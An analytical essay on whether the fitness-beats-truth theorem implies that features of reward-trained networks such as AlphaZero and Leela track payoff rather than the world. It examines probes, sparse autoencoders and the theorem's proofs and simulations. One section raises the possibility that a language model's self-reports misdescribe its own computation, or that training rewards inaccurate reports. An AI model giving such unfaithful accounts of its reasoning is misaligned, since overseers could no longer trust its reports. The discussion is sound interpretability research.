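# Does the fitness-beats-truth theorem apply to the features of reward-trained neural networks?

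## What does it mean for a network's features to be an interface?

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash et al., 2021) proves that choosing by expected payoff does at least as well as choosing by the single most probable state of the world, and usually better. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, takes the theorem to show that evolution shaped our senses to guide useful behaviour, not to depict the world.

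Artificial neural networks raise a similar question, because training also shapes many of them to increase a score. If selection gives animals percepts that track payoffs, training by reward might give networks internal states that track reward. Some people would go further and doubt explanations of how a network works, whether they come from researchers or from the model itself. Whether the theorem supports either conclusion depends on what "interface" means and what the interface is supposed to hide.

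### Hoffman's desktop icons

Hoffman, in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, compares percepts with the icons on a computer screen. The icon for a text file may be green, rectangular and in the middle of the desktop, but the file itself is none of these things. The icon is useful because it hides the voltages, magnetic fields and software behind it, so a user can delete the file by dragging the icon to the trash without knowing what a transistor is. Critics ask why, if percepts are only icons, Hoffman would not pick up a rattlesnake. He replies that we should take icons seriously but not literally, since dragging one carelessly can still destroy months of work.

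On this account, a payoff function shapes the icons. It assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each pair of state and action, and selection or training pushes that number up. Biologists call the number fitness, and machine-learning engineers call it reward. In Hoffman's example, a piece of raw beef is worth a lot to a hungry cheetah but nothing to a cow or to a sated cheetah looking to mate. A percept tuned to payoff could therefore differ between two animals in front of the same object.

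Hoffman draws much larger conclusions, including that space and time are our species' desktop and physical objects are the icons on it. The question about networks does not depend on those conclusions. For a chess program, "the world" is the position on the board, which a researcher can inspect in full, whereas nobody can do that with the reality Hoffman has in mind.

### Activations, features and a chess example

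AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its network. The input is the position, encoded as a stack of 8 × 8 grids of numbers. One grid marks the player's own knights, another the opponent's pawns, and so on. Twenty layers transform this input in turn, and each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, called its activations. The network uses the final layer's activations to compute a value between −1 and 1, which is its forecast of the result, and a probability for each possible move.

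We can divide such a network into an encoding, which maps the world or the input to internal states, and a readout, which maps internal states to actions. A layer can discard information about the board or make it easier for later layers to use, but it cannot add information that the input lacked. The question to ask about an encoding is therefore which information it preserves.

A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for some property. Suppose a pattern in a chess network is strongly active whenever the player's king is exposed. It may stand for "king in danger", which is the obvious label, or only for "this position is bad for the player", since players with exposed kings tend to lose and the network was trained on wins and losses.

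Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict the king-safety score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The score depends on factors such as the pieces attacking squares around the king and the pawns sheltering it. For each layer, with z as the list of activations, they chose weights w and a constant b to bring w·z + b as close as possible to the score. They fitted the probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty on the weights kept the probe simple, so that it would pick up structure already in the network rather than compute king safety itself.

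A good probe result shows that the layer carries the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network has a king-safety feature. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that correlates with it, and "bad for me" usually accompanies "king in danger".

A sparse autoencoder needs no property chosen in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active components. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the approximation as

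x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here x is the list of activations, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. For any one input, most of these numbers are zero. A common way to find such a decomposition, described in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), is to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ(x). The researcher then looks at the inputs for which fᵢ(x) is largest and gives the direction dᵢ a name.

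Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for Leela Chess Zero, a later program that also learned by self-play. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reconstruct a layer's output from its input. Two of their components resemble the example. One, "Low Value", is active on every square when the network's forecast is below −0.8. The other is active on the square where the opponent's queen threatens to give checkmate.

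The second name fits loosely. In the sample that Lin and colleagues checked, 67% of the component's activations met their written rule for it, but the component was active in only 10% of the cases that the rule covers. They suspect that the network makes finer distinctions than the rule does. The method finds candidate components, which people then name.

### Payoff-tracking and world-tracking

An encoding is veridical if it preserves distinctions or structure, such as order, that exist in the world independently of the observer. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, calls an encoding fully veridical when every state of the world has its own internal state, and defines a weaker grade, ecological veridicality, in which an encoding may merge states that none of the agent's tasks distinguishes. An interface encoding in Hoffman's sense merges states of equal payoff, however much they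 differ in other ways.

The same contrast applies to single features. A payoff-tracking feature distinguishes situations only when their payoffs or best actions differ. A world-tracking feature distinguishes them by a property of the world, even when their payoffs and best actions are the same. For example, two nearly hopeless chess positions might have the same value, −0.9, and the same best move, but in the first the king is exposed, while in the second the king is safe and the player is a rook down. A feature that tracks whether the king is in danger is active only in the first position, while a feature that tracks "position is bad for me" is equally active in both.

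A feature that means "move the king now" can separate two positions of equal value and still count as payoff-tracking, because the best move differs between them. In most real games, danger to the king does change the value or the best move, so the two sorts of feature behave alike. They differ only when positions have the same value and the same best move. We therefore can't tell from the name "checkmate threats" which sort Leela's component is, because a threat of mate nearly always changes what the player should do.

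Researchers already debate a version of this question when they discuss the "world model" inside a network. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) contrast two views. On the realist view, a world model reflects reality, and capable networks grow alike because they all approximate the same reality. On the pragmatist view, a world model guides action by keeping the differences that matter to the system's goals, and networks grow alike only where they face similar demands. Bosch and colleagues prefer the second view. They borrow the word *Umwelt*, which means the part of the world that a creature can sense and act upon, and argue that a network's architecture, training data and objective give it an *Umwelt* too. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours pick out different things in an image, and neither is objectively the worse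 model of the world. This position is milder than Hoffman's, because a selective model can be accurate about whatever it includes.

### Reward, labels and next words

If the objective helps to determine the features, it matters which objective a network had. In reward training, the system acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. AlphaZero starts with random weights and no instruction about concepts such as king safety. It plays itself, using a search through possible continuations. Gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce an error, then brings the network's forecasts closer to the results of those games and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search rated highest.

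The network in the example has to output a forecast of the result, so some signal for "bad for me" must exist near its output, whatever the theorem implies. Finding one there is weak evidence for the interface view. Learning what else the network encodes before its output is more informative.

In training on labels, by contrast, people supply the right answer for every example. If grandmasters marked thousands of positions as "king in danger" or "king safe", and a network learned to reproduce their marks, a king-danger feature would be unsurprising. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero partly to avoid this problem, since it was trained without human games or human categories.

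Language models are usually trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts the next word in a text (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). It isn't rewarded for acting well, only penalised for giving the actual next word a low probability, and this penalty is called the loss. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that an encoding reaches the lowest possible loss only if it separates all states of the world that lead to different next-word probabilities in the training contexts. Chess commentators describe a king under attack differently from a missing rook, even when the two positions are equally losing, so pretraining on their commentary favours separating the two.

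Reward training comes afterwards. The model writes answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and training adjusts the model to raise the scores. The network already has many features when this training starts, whereas AlphaZero has learned nothing about chess before its first game. A result about reward may therefore apply to one kind of system and not to the other.

### Three relations that the question runs together

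The desktop comparison can mislead when applied to a neural network. A desktop icon hides the workings of the computer, whereas a percept in Hoffman's theory hides the world outside the observer. Because a network is itself a computation, it is easy to confuse the claim that its features do not give it a true picture of the world with the claim that they do not give us a true picture of the network. A third claim, about what models say about themselves, often accompanies these two.

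(a) *Feature to world* is the relation between a network's feature and the world or input it responds to. In the chess example, the question is whether the pattern varies with how exposed the king is or only with the player's prospects. The terms payoff-tracking and world-tracking describe this relation.

(b) *Description to computation.* Suppose a researcher writes that the network retreats the rook because it detects danger to the king. Even if the feature tracks that danger perfectly, the description may be false, because another part of the network may produce the rook move. A description of a payoff-tracking feature could also be entirely accurate, for example "This pattern marks bad positions and makes the network play for a draw."

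*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for such accounts. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. Here, a faithful description is one that meets the second standard. The paper also adopts three conditions from earlier work by Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe checks. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher inserts the "king in danger" pattern while the king is safe, the network should play as though the king were in danger.

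Descriptions can fail for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight directions. People may also have no word for a feature. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games.

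(c) *Self-report to computation.* Unlike AlphaZero, a language model that plays chess can explain its moves in words. If asked why it retreated the rook, it might say that its king was in danger. If the king was in danger but the model produced the move by recalling a familiar opening, its answer would describe the board correctly but not the computation behind the move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, as a way of explaining the whole system, which they distinguish from explaining the network inside it.

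The fitness-beats-truth theorem is about the relation between features and the world. It compares ways of choosing an action based on a percept, and doesn't cover how a researcher describes an organism's brain or how the organism describes its own. Any claim about descriptions or self-reports therefore needs a further argument. For descriptions, we would have to show that researchers name features after things in the world when those features track only payoffs. For self-reports, we would have to show that the reports draw on the same features as the model's moves, or that training rewards inaccurate reports. The second possibility involves a different payoff function, which scores what the model says about its move rather than the move itself.

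## What does the fitness-beats-truth theorem prove?

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Chetan Prakash, Kyle Stephens, Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chris Fields model an animal that chooses between territories or pieces of food that it knows only through its senses. W is the set of possible states of the world, such as the amounts of food a territory might hold. A prior gives the probability of each state before the animal senses anything. X is a finite set of percepts, and a fixed map from W to X determines which percept each state produces. The payoff function f gives each state a value of zero or more.

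Several states usually produce the same percept. The map may also be noisy, so that one state sometimes produces one percept and sometimes another. A percept x therefore leaves the animal unsure which state w it faces. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which is the probability of each state given the percept:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) P(w) / P(x)

The theorem compares two strategies for animals that have the same prior, map and payoff function. The strategies differ only in how the animals use the posterior.

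An animal using the *Truth* strategy finds the single most probable state for each percept on offer (the MAP estimate, written w_x). It then compares the payoffs f(w_x) and takes the option with the highest payoff.

For each percept x, an animal using the *fitness-only* strategy averages the payoffs of all the states w that could have produced it, weighting each payoff by the state's probability given x. This average is the expected payoff, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x). The animal takes the option with the highest F(x).

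Truth is also a strategy for getting payoffs, since its last step is to choose the state with the highest payoff. Its name comes from a standard approach in vision science, which treats seeing as inferring which scene most probably produced the image on the retina. That scene is the MAP estimate, the single guess most likely to be exactly right. Prakash and colleagues quote the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who wrote in a textbook that "vision is useful precisely because it is so accurate", and the Truth strategy is their formal version of that claim.

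### Three foods and two percepts

The paper illustrates the difference with three foods. Food 1 is rare and very nourishing, while the other two are common and much less nourishing.

| | Prior | Payoff | Chance of percept x₁ | Chance of percept x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Food 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Food 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The animal must choose between two items, one that produces x₁ and one that produces x₂. The overall probability of x₁ is (1/4)(1/7) + (3/4)(3/7) + (1/4)(3/7) = 13/28, which leaves 15/28 for x₂. By Bayes' rule, the item that produces x₁ is food 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For the other item, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5.

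A Truth animal therefore takes x₁ to be food 2 and x₂ to be food 3. Food 2 pays 4 and food 3 pays 3, so it chooses x₁. On average, it earns

F(x₁) = (1/13) × 20 + (9/13) × 4 + (3/13) × 3 = 5

A Fitness-only animal compares this with

F(x₂) = (1/5) × 20 + (1/5) × 4 + (3/5) × 3 = 6.6

and chooses x₂. Food 1 is never the most probable food, so it never enters Truth's comparison. Yet it is worth five times as much as food 2, and it lies behind x₂ one time in five.

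### From expected payoffs to an evolutionary game

Part of the theorem is true by definition. The Fitness-only strategy selects the option x_F with the highest expected payoff F. If the Truth strategy selects x_T, then F(x_T) ≤ F(x_F) for any world, prior and payoff function.

This becomes a claim about evolution through a game in which the animals meet in pairs. Both see the same options, one chooses first, and the other chooses from what is left. Each is equally likely to go first. With the two items from the food example, the average earnings are as follows.

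| | Against Fitness-only | Against Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-only earns | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Truth earns | 5 | 5.8 |

Two animals of the same type want the same item, so each gets it half the time and averages (5 + 6.6)/2 = 5.8. Animals of different types want different items, so each gets the one it wants.

Fitness-only earns 0.8 more than Truth against either opponent. The paper applies the replicator equation, a standard model of a very large population in which a type spreads when it earns more than the average. In this model, a type that does better against every opponent eventually takes over, even if it starts out rare. For finite populations, the paper uses a known result that also requires Fitness-only to earn more against Truth than Truth earns against Fitness-only. This condition holds here because Fitness-only earns 6.6 and Truth earns 5.

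Animals in an all-Truth population would earn 5.8 each, the same as animals in an all-Fitness-only population, because each pair divides the same two items. Truth animals die out in the mixed population because they leave the better item to their rivals.

The general proof follows the same lines. If the two types prefer different options, Fitness-only does better against both opponents. If they prefer the same option, each should get it half the time. The 2017 preprint applies this rule to Truth, which receives the average of its first and second choices, but gives Fitness-only its second choice every time. Fitness-only can then fall behind, so the preprint goes on to estimate how often the two types prefer the same option.

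The entry looks like a mistake. If the even-chance rule applies to both types, Fitness-only earns the average of the two highest expected payoffs. Truth's two choices cannot average more, so under this rule Fitness-only is never at a disadvantage. Barring exact ties in expected payoff, the two types do equally well only if they agree on both their first and second choices. This part of the theorem is therefore stronger than the version in the preprint.

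### How often do the two strategies disagree?

The theorem's best-known part is a bound. Over all possible payoff functions and priors, Prakash and colleagues state, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of percepts. This gives 1/3 for 4 percepts, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101. For three percepts the bound is 0 and for two it is −1, so it has no bearing on the food example. The authors conclude that as perceptual systems grow richer, Truth becomes almost certain to lose.

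The proof derives the bound by counting. Suppose there are n percepts and each strategy has a favourite. The favourites can coincide in n ways. The proof divides n by n(n − 1)/2, which it treats as the number of ways to pair the percepts. The result, 2/(n − 1), is the proof's figure for the probability that the favourites coincide, and subtracting it from 1 gives the bound.

However, n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of *different* options, and the favourites do not coincide in any of those. If each strategy can pick any of n options, there are n² combinations, and the strategies pick the same option in n of them. The probability of a coincidence would then be 1/n, and the probability of disagreement would be 0.75 for 4 percepts, about 0.91 for 11 and about 0.99 for 101. These figures are higher than the paper's, so the bound would still hold if this were the only mistake.

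A more serious problem is that the count treats the two choices as unrelated. The preprint justifies this by noting that "there is no canonical relation" between the payoff function and the prior. That may be so, but each strategy's choice depends on both of them. The payoff of the most probable state, which is all that Truth looks at, is also one of the terms in the expected payoff, and the one with the largest weight:

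F(x) = P(w_x | x) f(w_x) + the contributions of the other states

A percept whose most probable state has a high payoff therefore tends to have a high expected payoff too. The strength of this tendency depends on how much uncertainty the percept leaves. If we assign payoffs to states at random, independently and with the same variance, the correlation between f(w_x) and F(x) is the largest posterior probability divided by the square root of the sum of the squared posterior probabilities. If a percept leaves 100 states about equally likely, the correlation is about 0.1, and the two strategies' choices are almost independent. The correlation is 0.71 if the percept leaves two states about equally likely, and 0.99 if one state has a probability of 90% and another has 10%.

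In the extreme case, each percept corresponds to exactly one state, so F(x) equals f(w_x) and the two strategies always agree. Yet for 101 such percepts, the bound implies that they disagree at least 98% of the time. The bound therefore does not hold in every world that the set-up allows. It is a reasonable guide only where each percept covers many states whose payoffs vary widely.

The objection that random payoffs are a poor model of nature would conflict with *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), in which the theorem's authors prove separate results about payoff functions. The paper defends giving every possible payoff function equal weight as the "canonical unbiased measure", and says that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to explain why natural selection would dictate it. Drawing each state's payoff independently and evenly from a finite list is the same as giving every payoff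 function equal weight, so the two choices are correlated even under that assumption.

Even a correct count would measure only how often the favourites differ. The strength of selection against Truth depends on how much payoff Truth loses when they do. A disagreement between options with expected payoffs of 6.60 and 6.59 would count the same as one between options with expected payoffs of 6.6 and 5.

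The preprint's abstract also says that a more complex world and payoffs that change over time increase the pressure against veridical perception. The abstract of the 2021 journal version omits both factors, but still describes a "quantitative measure" of how far Fitness-only dominates and how this grows with the number of percepts. It also makes the result conditional on the view that to perceive is to infer what the objective world is like.

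### What does Truth do wrong?

A third animal tries to be as accurate as its senses allow. When it perceives x₂, it concludes that the item is food 1 with probability 1/5, food 2 with probability 1/5 and food 3 with probability 3/5. This is a better account of the world than simply concluding "food 3", because it includes everything the percept reveals. If the animal then chooses by expected payoff, it picks x₂, whose expected payoff is 6.6.

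This is the calculation that defines Fitness-only. The paper describes Fitness-only as making no attempt to estimate the true state of the world. It makes no single estimate, but by the paper's own definition it uses the probability of every state. Both strategies start with the same posterior, and Truth loses because it discards most of it and treats a guess that is right 60% of the time as certain. Someone who eats a wild mushroom because it is probably edible makes the same mistake, and we wouldn't usually blame that on too much concern for the truth.

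An animal can earn the same 6.6 without doing the calculation. Natural selection might give it a preference for x₂ and nothing inside that corresponds to the three foods. The theorem does not distinguish this animal from one that keeps track of all three probabilities, because both make the same choice and the game scores only choices. In the terms used for networks, the animal that tracks the probabilities may represent the world in detail, while the other represents only which percept is better.

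### What if each food has its own percept?

In the food example, the animal sorts three foods into two percepts, and does so unreliably. Suppose instead that it has three percepts and no noise, so that each food always produces its own percept. The posterior probability of the right food is now 1, so the expected payoffs that Fitness-only compares are the same as the payoffs that Truth compares, namely 20, 4 and 3. If all three foods are on offer, both strategies choose food 1 and earn 20.

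The comparison between 20 and 6.6 is a little unfair, because the better-sighted animals also have a guaranteed chance to take food 1. For a fairer test, we can keep the original offer, one item that would have produced x₁ and another that would have produced x₂, and let the animals see which food each item really is. If the items are independent, at least one of them is food 1 with probability 17/65. Otherwise, the best on offer is food 2 with probability 39/65 and food 3 with probability 9/65. The expected earnings are

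(17 × 20 + 39 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 65 ≈ 8.05

With the same items, accurate perception yields about 1.45 more than the best possible use of the blurred percepts, and it helps Truth and Fitness-only equally.

This is an instance of a general rule that making more distinctions never lowers the best possible score, because an animal can ignore a distinction it doesn't need by responding to both percepts in the same way. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, listed all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely world states into categories and worked out the best score that each grouping allows on three simple tasks. They then compared pairs of groupings in which the finer one keeps every distinction the other makes and adds more. The finer grouping allowed a higher score in 90 of the 135 comparisons and the same score in the other 45. The rule leaves out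 any penalty for making distinctions, and a finer grouping may still do worse overall if that penalty is large.

In the three-food world, an animal that perceives the foods more accurately gains more fitness, provided that the added accuracy requires no extra resources. Stronger readings of the theorem overlook this. According to *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023), the idea that perceiving the truth makes an animal fitter is "flatly contradicted by the mathematics of evolution itself", but the fitness-beats-truth theorem doesn't contradict that idea.

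### Decision rules and encodings

The theorem compares animals that perceive the world in the same way but rank their percepts differently. In the preprint's notation, the Truth strategy is P_T = d_T ∘ p and the Fitness-only strategy is P_F = d_F ∘ p, where p maps world states to percepts and d puts the percepts in order of preference. Truth ranks percepts by the payoff of the most probable state, and Fitness-only ranks them by expected payoff.

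Animals using P_T and P_F distinguish exactly the same states of the world, because reordering percepts neither merges two of them nor splits one. The original paper's term for P_T and P_F, "perceptual strategies", suggests instead that one animal sees more truly than the other. Dalla Riva proves for his own model that renaming percepts in this way does not change how well an encoding can perform. Both orderings rank percepts by some measure of payoff, not by a quantity in the world such as the amount of food.

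The two animals share an encoding and differ in their readouts. The theorem shows that one readout is at least as good as the other. It does not show which encoding selection would favour, because it does not compare different encodings. Similarly, a chess program could have two rules for choosing a move from the same layer of activations. We could prove that one rule wins more games without learning whether the layer distinguishes an exposed king from a missing rook.

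The theorem does not compare encodings, although even Dalla Riva, in a careful account, introduces it as showing that encodings tuned to fitness generally dominate encodings that represent the world faithfully. The case for payoff-tracking percepts has to depend on simulations and separate theorems that do compare encodings.

### Does the fittest choice need a model of the world?

Robert Worden, a theoretical neurobiologist at University College London, accepts that Fitness-only is the better strategy but thinks that it often requires an accurate picture of the world. Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, asks what a brain would have to compute to give its owner the greatest possible fitness. In the notation above, an animal with percept x should take the action a that has the highest value of

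Σ P(w | x) f(w, a)

where f(w, a) is the average payoff of taking that action in state w. Fitness-only applies the same rule to the choice between items. The formula contains the probability of each state of the world, and those probabilities are facts about the animal's habitat.

Worden also works out that an animal can rely on the single most probable state when the posterior has one narrow, fairly symmetrical peak and payoffs change little across it. Many judgements of distance and position meet these conditions, since good eyesight leaves little doubt about where a branch is, and a tiny error in reaching for it does little harm. The three-food example uses the opposite kind of world, in which a single guess does badly. After x₂, the most probable food has a probability of only 3/5 and a payoff of 3, while a less probable food has a payoff of 20.

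Worden acknowledges that an animal need not carry out the full calculation, as long as it chooses *as if* it had. When the choice is simple, a short cut may be enough, such as "take the item that produces x₂". Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that this explains the theorem, because each animal in the game makes one simple choice, which territory it prefers, and for such a choice "fitness does not need truth".

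Worden thinks moving around is different, and says that here "fitness needs truth". An animal that walks, grasps, jumps and avoids collisions constantly makes finely graded choices that depend on where things are. Even a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hide or flee, may depend on how far away the burrow is. A separate shortcut for every choice is unlikely to exist, so the animal does better to build one map of its surroundings and use it for all of them. If the map were distorted, some of the choices would go wrong.

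His equation determines which actions are best but not how the brain arrives at them, so it doesn't prove this last step. The need for a map rests on his judgement that enough good short cuts are very unlikely. He also argues that the map must obey the geometry of ordinary space, because states that violate it never occur and so have a prior probability of zero. Hoffman would reject that premise, since he regards space as part of the interface. The disagreement about space doesn't matter for a chess program, but the uncertainty about short cuts does, because a program might play well by using many separate rules of thumb.

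Prakash and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They explain that they had to define both strategies in terms of inference about the world so that the two could compete on equal terms, though they don't believe perception works that way. They think the brain makes probabilistic inferences about its own perceptual representations, which need not resemble the objective world. They argue that vision scientists wrongly assume that the vocabulary of our percepts is the right vocabulary for describing reality. The condition in the 2021 abstract fits this defence, because the claim there is that the truth-seeking strategy loses even if perception is inference about the world, as vision scientists suppose.

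The argument fails because some strategies based on inference about the world don't lose. The winning strategy, as defined in the theorem, infers the probability of every world state and uses all of those probabilities. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reject the view that perception should settle on the most probable scene and ignore the alternatives. It is not a reason to reject inference about the world, since an animal that infers and uses all the probabilities earns the highest payoff available from its percepts.

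The authors offer an alternative account, in which richer percepts evolve because they carry more information about expected payoffs. For instance, a three-dimensional visual world would help an animal choose better without representing reality any more accurately. The theorem is compatible with this account and with Worden's, because an animal with either kind of percept could follow the Fitness-only rule.

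## Does selection favour representations that distort the world?

Years before the fitness-beats-truth theorem, *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) used simulated games between animals with different encodings to test which encoding selection favours. In each game, two animals choose in turn among several territories, usually three, each holding between 1 and 100 units of a resource such as food. An animal's fitness is the payoff from its territory minus a penalty for the information it uses.

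In the simplest game, more food is always better. An animal called *truth* perceives the exact amount in each territory. Its rival, *simple*, sees green if the amount is above a threshold and red otherwise, and picks at random among the green territories. Simple wins for most thresholds, but it has the advantage of always choosing first, because Mark and colleagues assume that seeing less takes less time. With the best threshold, about 58, and nothing deducted for information, their formulas give simple an average of about 70 units and truth about 55. Simple's percepts are coarse but accurate, because every green territory holds more food than every red one.

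### Three ways of seeing a resource

A later game in the paper tests Hoffman's idea more directly. The payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at 50 units and has a standard deviation of 20. Many real payoffs have this shape. For example, an animal can die of thirst if it has too little water or drown if it has too much.

Three types of animal compete. The truth type perceives the exact quantity and knows the payoff for each quantity. The order-preserving type has three percepts, each covering one unbroken range of quantities. The interface type also has three percepts, but two of them each cover two separate ranges. It sees one colour near 50, a second colour in a band on either side, and a third at both extremes. The table shows each type's average payoff against the interface type.

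| | Information is free | Truth pays 10% of its average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Interface | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Order-preserving | 59.1 | 58.7 |

The truth type wins if obtaining information takes little or nothing from its payoff. The interface type takes over once this deduction exceeds about 4.3% of the truth type's payoff. This threshold falls to 2.8% with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each of three territories.

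However, most of the truth type's penalty for using information comes from storing payoffs rather than from perception. The truth type perceives three quantities and also stores the payoffs of all 100 possible quantities. Under the paper's settings, the penalty is equivalent to 20 bits for perceiving and 66 for storing. The stored payoffs belong to the readout, not the encoding, and an animal that had learned "the closer to 50, the better" could manage with far less storage. If the model penalised only perception, the penalty per bit would have to be about five times as large before the interface type could beat the truth type.

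The contest between the other two types is a cleaner test of encodings because both have three percepts and the same deduction from their payoffs. The interface type earns about 3 units, or roughly 5%, more against every opponent.

Mark and colleagues wrote that their simulations showed that selection can drive veridical perceptions to extinction, not that it always does. Hoffman later made the stronger claim that veridical perceptions are "never more fit" than equally complex perceptions tuned to fitness.

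### A robot that evolves its own colours

In those games the researchers designed the percepts. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark instead evolved them with a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions over many generations and favours those with higher scores. A simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid in which each square holds 0 to 10 units of water. For drinking 0 to 10 units, it scores 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points respectively.

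The robot sees its own square and the four next to it, but only as red or green. Eleven genes determine whether each quantity looks red or green, and another 243 determine how the robot responds to each combination it might see. After 500 generations the robots foraged well. In every scheme that evolved, one colour stood for 0, 1, 9 and 10 units and the other for 2 to 8, though which colour stood for which group was a matter of chance.

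The payoffs explain this result. Squares with 2 to 8 units are worth 6.6 points on average, and the rest are worth 0.5. If the robot divided the scale in the middle, squares with 0 to 5 units would average 4.8 points and squares with 6 to 10 would average 3.8, so the colours would hardly help it. Dividing the scale lower down also preserves order and makes the colours a fairly good guide, since squares with 0 or 1 unit average 0.5 points and squares with 2 to 10 average 5.2. The evolved scheme is better than this lower division too, but by much less than it is better than the middle one.

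In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Singh and Prakash explain that Hoffman's group treats equal ranges as the truthful choice because they give the most precise estimate of a quantity when all quantities are equally common. The psychologist John Hummel had objected that an order-preserving animal could do as well as an interface animal if one of its categories straddled the peak. Singh and Prakash replied that moving the boundaries this way makes the estimates less precise, and so less truthful. By that standard, an encoding can preserve order perfectly and still count as tuned to fitness.

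### What does preserving order cost?

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez rebuilt the game in a form that lets us quantify Hummel's objection. An animal chooses one of three items, each with a detectable value between 0 and 1, such as the colour of a banana on a scale from green through yellow to black. The encoding turns this value into one of four signals. The animal takes the item with the highest-ranked signal, breaking ties at random. Martínez then searched numerically for the boundaries between signals that give the highest average payoff.

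| Payoff | Best order-preserving encoding | Best encoding of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with the value | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Bell curve, peak at 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.675 |

The best encoding preserves order when the payoff rises steadily, but it is an interface when the payoff is a bell curve (with a standard deviation of 0.15). The interface's top signal covers a narrow range around the peak, and each of the other signals covers two bands, one on either side of the peak.

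Most of the gap between 0.479 and 0.675 comes from the readout. Martínez's rule makes the animal prefer signals in the same order as the values they stand for. If the encoding also preserves order, the top signal has to cover the peak and everything beyond it, so the animal takes black bananas as readily as yellow ones. In the 2010 game, by contrast, the order-preserving animal could prefer its middle category.

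Given the same freedom, Martínez's animal earns about 0.65 with boundaries at 0.35, 0.60 and 0.72 if it prefers the second signal, then the third, then the first. Hummel was therefore nearly right, since preserving order lowers this animal's earnings only slightly if the boundaries and the readout suit the payoff.

### Counting payoff functions

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* uses counting instead of simulations. It argues that selection tunes perception to payoffs, so if the payoff function does not preserve some structure in the world, percepts tuned to it will not either. The paper then calculates what share of all possible payoff functions preserve a given structure, such as the order from less to more.

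It counts only functions that give the highest possible payoff to at least one state, since otherwise no animal could earn that payoff. With n states and m payoff values, there are mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ such functions. A function preserves order if the payoff either never falls or never rises as the quantity rises.

Take three states (little, some and much food) and the payoffs 0, 1 and 2. There are 27 − 8 = 19 functions to consider. Writing the payoffs of the three states in a row, the functions that never fall are 002, 012, 022, 112, 122 and 222. Reversing them gives the functions that never rise. As 222 is in both lists, 11 different functions preserve order. The other eight include 020, the smallest version of a bell curve. (The paper's formula gives 12 because it counts 222 twice, which makes no difference in the long run.)

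| States and payoff values | Functions considered | Order-preserving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 5 of each | 2,101 | 139 | 6.6% |
| 10 of each | 6,513,215,599 | 97,239 | 0.0015% |

The share tends to zero as the numbers grow. The paper proves similar results for three other structures: permutation groups, which describe rearrangements of objects; cyclic groups, which describe rotations; and measurable spaces, which specify the events that can have probabilities. The result about rotations is less surprising than it sounds, because the payoffs would have to form a cycle to preserve a cycle of states, and fitness does not wrap around from its highest value to its lowest.

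All four results give every payoff function equal weight, so knowing the payoff of six units of water doesn't help predict the payoff of seven. Real payoffs have more structure, as the paper's own examples show. Oxygen sustains human life only in a narrow range, and too much or too little glucose in the blood is harmful, so both payoffs rise to a single peak and then fall.

With ten states and ten payoff values, only about 0.07% of the functions in the count rise steadily, fall steadily, or rise to one peak and then fall. The paper's best examples have these shapes, so the count is a poor guide to the payoffs animals face. Martínez cites the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who considers it "unwarranted" to assume that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world.

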